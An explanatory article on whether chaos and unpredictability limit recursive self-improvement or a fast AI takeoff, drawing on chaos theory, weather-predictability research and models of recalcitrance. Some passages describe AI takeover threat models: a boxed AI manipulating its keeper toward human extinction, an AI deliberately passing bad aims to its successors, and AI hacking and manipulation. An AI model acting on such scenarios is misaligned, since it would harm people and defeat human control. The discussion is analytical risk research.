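# Do chaos and unpredictability limit a fast AI takeoff or an intelligence explosion?

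## What is the dispute about?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, each better at the job than the last. Researchers and philosophers have argued for sixty years about whether one could happen and how quickly. Some objections are based on unpredictability. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead or say today which of next year's experiments will work, and the critics doubt that a much greater intelligence could do much better. If they are right, a self-improving AI might stall, improve slowly, or develop in ways nobody intended. Their opponents answer that an agent can often steer what it cannot predict, and that humans are probably nowhere near the limits of foresight.

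### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the original case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *The coming technological singularity* (1993).

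This reasoning has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap in *The Singularity*. He points out that if people built the machine, it is one of the things people can design. Since the machine is a better designer than any person, it can design something better than the best that people can design, and therefore something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.

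Each step relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks this thesis is the most promising part of the argument to challenge. Intelligence might have an upper limit, a more intelligent system might be no better at designing other systems, or returns might diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain in one generation that yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However many generations followed, the total gain over the starting system would never exceed about 21 percent, which is too small to count as an explosion.

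This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. The successor may be a modified version of the same AI or an entirely new one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and the open question is whether it leads to an explosion.

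Good's argument doesn't establish how fast an intelligence explosion would be. That takes a further idea, which Chalmers credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed in four years. Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter both expect physical limits to cut the series short. But Chalmers doubts that human brains are close to those limits, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes a similar point about present-day computers.

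In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days, weeks or months rather than years or decades. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* shows that usage varies widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, and called those lasting months or years "moderate". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economist Robin Hanson usually appears on the slow side of the debate, but he thinks AI could make the economy double every few months. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view in which the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. So an intelligence explosion need not involve a fast takeoff, and an objection to a fast takeoff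 may not apply to an intelligence explosion.

### What chaos is

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two Earths had identical atmospheres on Monday, except that the wind in a single valley blew slightly harder on one of them, nobody could tell them apart on Tuesday. But the difference would keep growing, and a few weeks later one Earth might have a storm where the other had sunshine. Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they can't tell which of the two Earths they are on. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts put the practical limit of weather forecasting at about ten days. Beyond that, they write, a detailed simulation does worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

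A chaotic system would do exactly the same thing if it started again from exactly the same state, so its behaviour is not random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, and the common belief that chaos refutes determinism comes from confusing determinism with predictability. Real systems also contain some noise from heat and quantum effects, and chaos can magnify it until it matters.

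Chaos is also different from complexity, because a simple rule can produce chaos. In one standard example, a number between zero and one is multiplied by one minus itself and then by a constant a little below four, and the process is repeated with the result. For many values of the constant, the resulting numbers are chaotic. A computer chip has billions of parts, but it does the same thing every time because its designers worked hard to make it so.

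Chaos also differs from a simple lack of data. One good survey is enough to show what is on an unmapped stretch of seabed. Better measurements help forecast a chaotic system too, but the gains diminish quickly, because each extra day of forecast requires cutting the starting error by the same factor again.

Chaos requires more than exponential growth in small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a number that grows by a tenth at every step, like a savings account at 10 percent interest. If two accounts start a penny apart, the gap between them grows exponentially, but both balances are still easy to forecast. In a chaotic system, the motion also folds back on itself, so it stays within bounds while neighbouring paths keep separating and mixing. That is why we can't predict the exact temperature in London three weeks from now, though it is certain to fall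 within a familiar range.

Many unpredictable things are not chaotic, or at least nobody has shown that they are. Markets may well be partly chaotic. But traders look for patterns and act on any they find, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) treats this as the better explanation of why prices are so hard to forecast.

### Three arguments from unpredictability

Critics of the intelligence explosion draw on several of these kinds of unpredictability, often together, so three separate arguments tend to get confused with one another.

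One argument is that the world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be worth much. Heninger and Johnson have developed this argument in the most detail, using chaos in the strict sense. They start from an 1814 passage in which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. A real superintelligence would have to work from measurements, which are never perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system the error grows until it makes the forecast useless. Some tasks therefore have a low skill ceiling, meaning that the best performance any intelligence could reach, given physical law and the available information, is not very good.

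AI Impacts illustrates the idea with three games. Most people learn as children to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine cannot play it better than they do. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on human play, and machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997. In pinball, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot beyond a few bounces. A machine might still win by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the worst parts of the table, but not by predicting further ahead.

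If this argument is sound, the ceiling on what AI can do is lower than people assume, at least for some tasks. AI Impacts has in mind a kind of story told among people who worry about AI. A machine in a box says one sentence to its keeper, the keeper speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow ends in nanofactories and the death of everyone. According to the argument, no intelligence could plan such a chain. A low ceiling would be good news for anyone who fears an AI takeover, since people would be less badly outmatched. But Heninger and Johnson are writing mainly about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. Their point is an objection to the intelligence explosion itself only if building better AI, or profiting from it, depends on the sort of forecast that chaos makes impossible.

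The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the related claim that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system. AI Impacts thinks this claim is too strong. Other writers reject the argument from chaos altogether. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would show that humans cannot plan either. In its view, the real issue is how much regularity in the world remains undiscovered. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, one commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* said that a limit on skill does not follow from the ball being unpredictable. Another, replying to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, said that intelligence consists in steering events towards the outcomes one wants, and that prediction is only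 part of it.

A second argument is that an agent cannot foresee in detail what a smarter successor will do, or be sure what it will want. Good made at least half of this argument in 1965. He wrote in his paper's abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge extended the argument and popularized the idea of a horizon beyond which present-day models of the future break down. The problem recurs with each generation of AI, because each AI is in roughly the same position toward its successor as people are toward the first one.

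The process would then lose direction. It could be as fast as anyone fears and reach the limits of physics, yet end up serving aims that neither the human designers nor the early systems had, which is no comfort to someone worried about AI. The prospect of losing direction could also stop the process, if an AI saw the problem and declined to build a successor it could not vouch for. Chalmers lists disinclination among the things that might prevent an explosion, along with disasters and active prevention, and Hutter rates it the most likely of them, though not very likely. However, Hutter thinks some general features of a society of such machines might remain predictable, even though people could not understand its details. Ord raises nearly the opposite worry, that one AI with bad aims might deliberately pass them on to all its successors, which would take a good deal of foresight and control.

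The remaining argument is that research takes time. Nobody knows beforehand which ideas will work, so progress depends on trial and error, and experiments take time however clever the person or machine that designs them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within days or hours as absurd on these grounds: "Scientific and engineering projects simply do not work over timescales that short." If this argument holds, the limit on AI capability might still be very high, and each system might still pass its aims on intact to the next, but reaching that limit could take years or decades. Governments would at least have time to notice. Ord's paper treats the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes, as the quantity on which the most explosive kinds of growth depend.

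For most of its history, this dispute was about machines that did not exist, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its findings on the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. A day after the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within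 a year.

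## How much further ahead can a greater intelligence see?

If two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance d₀ apart, the gap between them after a time t is, on average,

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. If λ is 0.7 per day, the gap doubles about once a day.

For a forecaster, one copy is the measured state and the other is the true one, so the gap is the error in the forecast. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance, Δ, which depends on what the forecast is for. Setting the gap equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

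T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/d₀)

Better instruments make d₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as d₀ shrinks. Each tenfold cut in d₀ adds about 2.3/λ to the horizon, which is a little over three days if errors double daily. A forecaster who can already measure to a thousandth of the tolerance would have to measure to a millionth of it to see twice as far. Faster computers and better theories help too, but only until the errors they remove are smaller than the measurement errors. A forecaster who only observes the system cannot change λ, however intelligent, because λ is a property of the system.

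### A worked example: pinball

Heninger's idealized game of pinball shows where the exponential growth comes from. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap L of 5 centimetres between each pair. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

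A ball whose path, if it continued straight on, would pass a disk's centre at a distance b strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Shifting the path sideways by a tiny distance db changes that angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Because the ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, its outgoing direction changes by 2dθ. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the shifted path is at least 2L dθ away from the original one. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least 2L/R times the old one. With Heninger's measurements, the gap grows by a factor of at least 5 per bounce, which means a Lyapunov exponent of at least 1.6 per bounce.

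An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one of the two paths could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres. A machine a thousand times as precise can predict about four more. Another thousandfold improvement, which reduces the initial error to the size of an atom, adds about four more. Making the placement a million times as precise therefore extends the prediction from about three bounces to about eleven.

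Heninger overstates how strict Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is by treating atomic precision as the best that physics allows. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the principle would allow someone to fix its position far more finely than the width of an atom. Heat is a more practical obstacle, since it keeps the atoms of the ball and the disks jiggling. But the exact limit matters little, because a player who could somehow start with an error a million times smaller than an atom could still predict only about 20 bounces instead of 12. Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't help either, because the wave spreads out at the same exponential rate, as Heninger explains in an appendix.

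### Two experiments on a computer

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, measured prediction horizons. One experiment squared a number, subtracted 1.9, and repeated this with each result. Guinn started one sequence at 0.5 and another at 0.5 plus 10⁻¹⁰, and counted the steps until they differed by more than 50 percent. This took 49 steps, and 74 when the starting difference was a million times smaller.

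These results fit the formula well. If a millionfold gain in accuracy adds 25 steps to the horizon, λ must be about 0.55 per step. Guinn also considered a starting error about 10²⁵ times smaller than the original, close to the Planck length, which he takes to be the smallest distance anyone could ever measure. With λ at 0.55, the formula gives 104 extra steps, for a horizon 3.1 times as long as the original, close to Guinn's figure of 3.14.

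His other experiment fits less well. It used the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the horizon was 1,865 seconds. With an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, it was 10,394 seconds, or 5.6 times as long. If λ were constant and the tolerance were about a metre, it would have been only 3.5 times as long.

The most likely explanation is that the Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average. Errors grow sharply when the three orbiting bodies pass close to each other, and more slowly in between. Guinn's numbers make sense if errors grew nearly twice as fast in the first 1,865 seconds as afterwards. The formula is therefore unreliable for any single short stretch of a chaotic path. Even so, an improvement by a factor of 10²⁵ produced less than a sixfold gain, and Guinn takes such results as evidence that superintelligent machines would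 plan only modestly better than people.

### When the horizon stays finite

Under the formula, a forecaster who kept shrinking d₀ could in principle see as far ahead as they liked, though this would take absurd precision. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose three-equation model of 1963 made chaos famous, later argued that some fluids do have a final limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a certain time, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

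In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the climate physicist Tim Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect and explains it using the different sizes of motion in the atmosphere. A storm system contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the storm's position and strength double about every three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. A forecaster who measures the storm perfectly but misses the eddies will soon be wrong about the clouds, and eventually about the storm. Measuring the eddies too leaves only errors in even smaller motions, but those grow faster again.

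Palmer illustrates the effect with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions. But if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as many days as the one before. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), which never exceeds 14 days.

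The physicists Jonathan Brisch and Holger Kantz put the same idea into a formula. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, replace the constant λ with a growth rate that rises as the error shrinks, a × d^(−β), where d is the size of the error and a and β are positive constants. The horizon is then

T = (Δ^β − d₀^β)/(aβ)

As d₀ approaches zero, T approaches the finite limit Δ^β/(aβ). Brisch and Kantz fitted their formula to published results from the US government's global forecast model. They expressed errors as a fraction of their maximum and found a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63, which puts the furthest possible horizon at just under 16 days.

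The difference from ordinary chaos appears after only a few improvements. The table shows how much each successive tenfold cut in the starting error would extend the horizon. For the weather, the cuts begin from an error one-tenth of the maximum.

| System | First tenfold cut | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger's pinball | 1.4 bounces | 1.4 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Guinn's squaring rule | 4.2 steps | 4.2 steps | 4.2 steps |
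| Weather, using Brisch and Kantz's fit | 2.9 days | 0.7 days | 0.2 days |

Brisch and Kantz read their data off another team's graph, and the claim of a finite horizon assumes that the trend continues for errors far smaller than any on the graph. In real air, the trend must stop at eddies of roughly a millimetre, because viscosity smooths them out. Below that size the ordinary formula applies again, but errors grow so fast that a further tenfold improvement would add only seconds. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) supports the practical conclusion. In its simulations of turbulence, the fastest errors grew at a rate set by the lifetime of the smallest eddies, and finer resolution could not extend the horizon beyond an upper limit.

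The theory, which requires errors to spread from small scales to larger ones and to double faster at smaller scales, has also drawn criticism. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists accept the theory more readily than the model Lorenz based it on. The main complaint about the model is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a distribution of energy across scales that does not suit that equation.

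No one has rigorously derived the finite prediction horizon from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Palmer links this open question to the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations always have smooth solutions. But proving that some specially arranged flows stop being smooth would not prove that small errors in ordinary turbulence always reach the largest scales within a fixed time.

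### Why published limits for weather differ

Meteorologists have measured prediction horizons more thoroughly than anyone else. Most of their published limits fall between about 10 and 16 days, and the estimates differ largely because the researchers were answering different questions.

Weather forecasters can now predict roughly ten days ahead. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) counts a forecast as skilful while its predicted departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. By this standard, the leading European model could forecast large-scale pressure patterns about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days ahead three decades later. It gained about a day per decade while computing power grew exponentially. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the gain was so steady because the problem was getting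 exponentially harder at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasters could see about two weeks ahead with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements. They ran the European model many times from slightly different starting states, on six dates in winter and summer. The runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather maps when the starting differences were as large as today's measurement errors, and 14 to 15 days when they were a tenth as large. A curve fitted to the results suggested that removing almost all of the remaining error would add only hours or even minutes. Brisch and Kantz used a different model and estimated the same limit at 15 to 16 days.

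These figures apply to weather patterns thousands of kilometres across. For features smaller than 1,000 kilometres, Zhang and colleagues put the limit at less than 10 days, and for those smaller than 200 kilometres at less than three. Local rain is predictable only one or two days ahead, according to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024). Some estimates are longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite a figure of about 23 days for forecasts that average many runs to cancel some of the random error.

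The two-week limit on weather prediction may not be fixed. The number comes from a 1966 report, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, which extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually decay but gives no rate. Brisch and Kantz list past estimates of the fundamental limit, including 7 days in 1957 and 10 days in 1967. Forecasters have since passed the 7-day limit and reached the 10-day one.

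The newer estimates have critics too. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the methods and experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who responded in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Durran and Gingrich (2014) argue that errors in the large-scale starting state may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather features more than tiny disturbances do. If so, better measurements of the large scales could still improve forecasts considerably, even if the smallest motions can't be measured.

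### What AI weather models have shown

Since about 2022, AI models trained on roughly forty years of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They have not extended the range of real forecasts far beyond ten days. But Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to argue that the atmosphere itself may be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

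Their method relied on hindsight. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast forward from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the result with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a set of 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state to reduce the error over 32 days. Those forecasts met the usual standard of skill for 27.5 days and stayed measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

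The exponential law also limited the experiment itself. With ordinary computer arithmetic, Vonich and Hakim could optimize over only about 14 days, because longer periods required finer adjustments than the numbers could represent. To reach 32 days, they had to double the number of digits.

Nobody could use this method to make a real forecast, since it requires knowing the weather in advance. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if the theory of a two-week limit were right, no starting state should produce a good month-long forecast. They suggested that errors in small motions might only weakly affect large ones.

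The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the record of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21 percent at four days, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) tested this explanation more directly by leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast itself. Changing about 90,000 numbers inside the model, a small fraction of the total, cut the ten-day error by about as much as changing the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error further.

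So a large improvement doesn't prove that the new starting state is closer to the truth, because it may come from fitting the model to one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain of how they first interpreted the 30-day result. The result still shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state, but it is weak evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

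Another reason to be cautious about using AI models to measure the limit is that they appear to lack the real butterfly effect, even though they are chaotic. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual. These errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, did not find the same rapid growth in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. However, three of the models started with so much small-scale variation that there was little room for growth.

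In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both the missing butterfly effect and the models' surprising accuracy to the same cause. The records used to train AI models leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average influence of those motions on large weather patterns but not the rapid growth of errors that comes with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps has no butterfly effect and a horizon of 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps shows something like the butterfly effect and has a horizon of only 2.0 days.

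Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simplified model of the atmosphere with large, slow variables and small, fast ones. A network given only the large variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system whose Lyapunov exponent was about eight times smaller than the true one. It forecast the large variables about seven times as accurately as a network given all the data.

A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring detail when predicting large patterns. The limits described above still apply, because the real atmosphere has small motions even when the model leaves them out. But an estimate of difficulty can be badly wrong if it assumes a particular method. By one earlier calculation, forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, yet AI models do it with forty years of data.

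### What stays predictable

Beyond the horizon, we can't predict a system's exact state, but we can still predict many facts about it. In Guinn's squaring rule, for example, the number stays between −2 and 2 no matter how many steps go by. An observer with crude instruments can discover this range, and measuring the starting value more precisely barely narrows it.

The climate is predictable in a similar way. Next July in London will almost certainly be warmer than next January, because the average temperature depends on the angle of the sun and not on the exact state of the air today. Forecasters can also predict how averages will shift when outside conditions change, such as when greenhouse gases accumulate.

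Forecasters can also predict probabilities, which are less precise than exact forecasts but more specific than long-run averages. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 35 of them produce rain, the chance of rain is about 70 percent. The spread of the runs also shows how far ahead forecasters can see on that occasion, since two weeks is only an average and some states of the atmosphere are much more predictable than others. Palmer notes that aid agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, but now send them ahead of extreme weather once its forecast probability passes a preset threshold.

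A greater intelligence would have no advantage over a patient human observer in working out the simplest statistics, such as the range of Guinn's numbers, but it might have one with more complicated statistics. Heninger and Johnson, who stress the limits of foresight more than most, accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting the statistics of chaotic motion.

They also describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics can be unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the averages and typical patterns change unpredictably over time, as if London's climate varied as erratically as its weather. Past records are a poor guide to what is normal in such a system. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several long-term patterns, each with its own statistics, depending on its starting state. If that state is close to the boundary between two patterns,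 a difference too small to measure can determine the system's long-term averages.

Some regularities may survive even after chaos has destroyed the detailed information about a system. Heninger and Johnson give the example of how a fluid's energy is spread among large and small motions. They think a superintelligence might discover some hard-to-find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the lost information.

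In certain idealized systems, even someone with perfect information cannot always predict long-run behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that the physicist Cris Moore designed in 1990. Its bumpers are arranged so that the ball's path carries out the steps of a computer program, and the ball leaves the machine only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will finish. So no general method can tell whether the ball will come out, even given its exact starting position and unlimited computing power.

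Moore's machine requires a ball whose position has infinitely many meaningful decimal places. Real objects have a finite number of parts, and someone could in principle work through every arrangement of them, so strict undecidability applies only to the idealized versions. In a real pinball machine, atomic jiggling limits prediction much sooner, ending Heninger's forecast after a dozen bounces.

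## Do limits on prediction make self-improvement pay less?

Even a millionfold gain in accuracy lets a forecaster see only a little further into a chaotic future. Several critics have built an argument against the intelligence explosion on facts like this one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is mostly the ability to predict, including the ability to predict the results of one's own actions.
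2. Prediction has a horizon, and even enormous gains in knowledge or computing power push it back only slightly.
3. Past a certain point, therefore, extra intelligence adds little to what an agent can achieve.
4. Designing better AI is one of the things an agent might try to achieve. Each round of self-improvement therefore pays less than the one before, and the loop stalls.

The second premise is well supported for chaotic systems such as the weather. The other steps are more doubtful, because prediction may be only part of intelligence, people may be far below the point where extra intelligence stops helping, and designing AI may not require predicting chaotic systems.

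### Saturation

The AI researcher Monica Anderson made an early version of the argument in a 2010 essay for the magazine H+. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes her claim that the world's inherent unpredictability puts an upper limit on any entity's effective intelligence. A machine could keep gaining memory and speed, but it would be no more intelligent in practice if the extra thinking no longer improved its decisions.

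Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, gave a fuller version of this argument in 2016. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) quotes the main passage. Simulating a complex world exactly takes exponentially more computation the further ahead the simulation runs. People and machines must therefore rely on simplified models, and every simplification differs from the real world in ways the modeller doesn't know. A planner might forecast tomorrow's traffic quite well by treating all drivers as alike. But traffic ten years from now also depends on which companies open offices in the city and which of them fail, and the model leaves that out.

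As a model runs further forward, such errors build up until, in Lawrence's words, "things become too misty to compute any more". Extra computing power then helps little, because making the model more accurate takes exponentially more computation. Since good decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Even a forecaster with perfect instruments would go wrong if the model were only approximate, so his argument does not depend on measurement errors.

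Lawrence compares this limit with the limit on precision in machining. Engineers used early lathes and milling machines to make parts for more precise machines, then used those to make parts for even better ones. This loop resembles recursive self-improvement. It produced tools far more precise than anything a person could make by hand, but physical limits kept their precision finite.

The comparison with machine tools is a good reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence, but not a low one, because machine tools far surpassed handwork before they came near their limits. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that intelligence will also saturate far above the present human level, though he doubts that the results will be unimaginable. Self-improvement that levelled off there could still be an intelligence explosion.

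### How quickly do improvements get harder?

Whether the loop levels off much sooner depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, meaning how strongly a system resists further improvement per unit of effort. He expresses the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is its recalcitrance.

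Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out what this relation implies. An AI that works on itself supplies some of the effort, so O grows with I. Benthall writes O = αI + β, where αI is the AI's own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders, such as human researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. But recalcitrance might rise along with intelligence. If R = γI + δ, then

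dI/dt = (αI + β)/(γI + δ)

As intelligence (I) becomes large, β and δ stop mattering and the rate of improvement settles at α/γ. A smarter AI does more work, but each improvement takes correspondingly more work to find, so growth is linear. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and rises by 1 every month. The first doubling takes one month, the next two, and the one after that four. Benthall thinks this could happen if an AI made the easy improvements first and then had to search harder for the rest.

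Rising recalcitrance doesn't always prevent an explosion, however. If quadrupling an AI's intelligence quadrupled its effort but only doubled its recalcitrance, growth would still accelerate. Growth stops accelerating only when recalcitrance rises at least as fast as effort, so critics have to show that returns diminish fast enough for that to happen.

The technologist Ramez Naam tried to quantify this in a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. He argued that if the work needed to design an AI rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, so its successor could be about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), which is 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence.

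But by the same arithmetic, the team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1. In Naam's example the team built an AI with an intelligence of 2, which must have taken four units of work. That AI would do eight units in the same time, enough to build a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8. If every AI had to start from scratch and had the same amount of time, the gains would shrink and intelligence would level off at 4. If each AI could build on the work of the last, growth would be linear, as in Benthall's second case.

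Naam's assumption therefore rules out runaway growth, but it doesn't make each successor worse than its designer. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also objects that Naam holds computing resources fixed. A capable AI could acquire more chips, which would increase effort faster than intelligence alone would allow.

### What self-modification cannot supply

Benthall expects recalcitrance to be high because an AI cannot do much to improve its predictions by changing only itself. He treats prediction as part of nearly every skill that would matter in an intelligence explosion. Hacking, for instance, involves predicting how computer networks will behave, and manipulation involves predicting how people will behave.

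His model of a predictor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H)/P(D)

Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis before the predictor sees some data, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. Suppose that 1 percent of a doctor's patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90 percent of people who have it and 10 percent of people who don't. By Bayes' rule, a patient who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of having the disease.

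The doctor could improve on this estimate in only a few ways, and Benthall's model gives an AI the same options. Many programs only approximate Bayes' rule, so an AI could become more accurate by rewriting itself to follow the rule more closely, but it can't do better than following it perfectly. It could also make its program faster to get through more calculations, but once the program is as efficient as possible, the hardware limits its speed.

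An AI would also predict better with a better prior. But the doctor can't just choose a more accurate starting figure than 1 percent. Only evidence could show that the figure is wrong, and Bayes' rule already takes the evidence into account. Benthall therefore calls the recalcitrance of the prior infinite.

That leaves data, the only factor with no upper bound in his model. The doctor can order more tests but can't get the results by thinking harder, and neither can an AI. It has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict, and how hard that is depends on the outside world. More data may not help, because a biased sample can make predictions worse. Even an AI that has perfected its calculations and reached the limits of its hardware can predict only as well as its data allows.

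Benthall concludes that an AI could not go through an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. It would also need better data and faster hardware. If these became harder to get as it improved, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) would rise and its growth would slow. He suggests that people who worry about AI should focus more on policy about who can collect and store data. He says the argument is not decisive.

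Benthall's conclusion covers only an AI that improves by modifying itself. Real AI systems can also read the internet and run experiments, and their developers buy more chips for them. For these systems, the argument depends on how quickly data and chips become harder to get, and Benthall lists the difficulty of getting more data as unknown.

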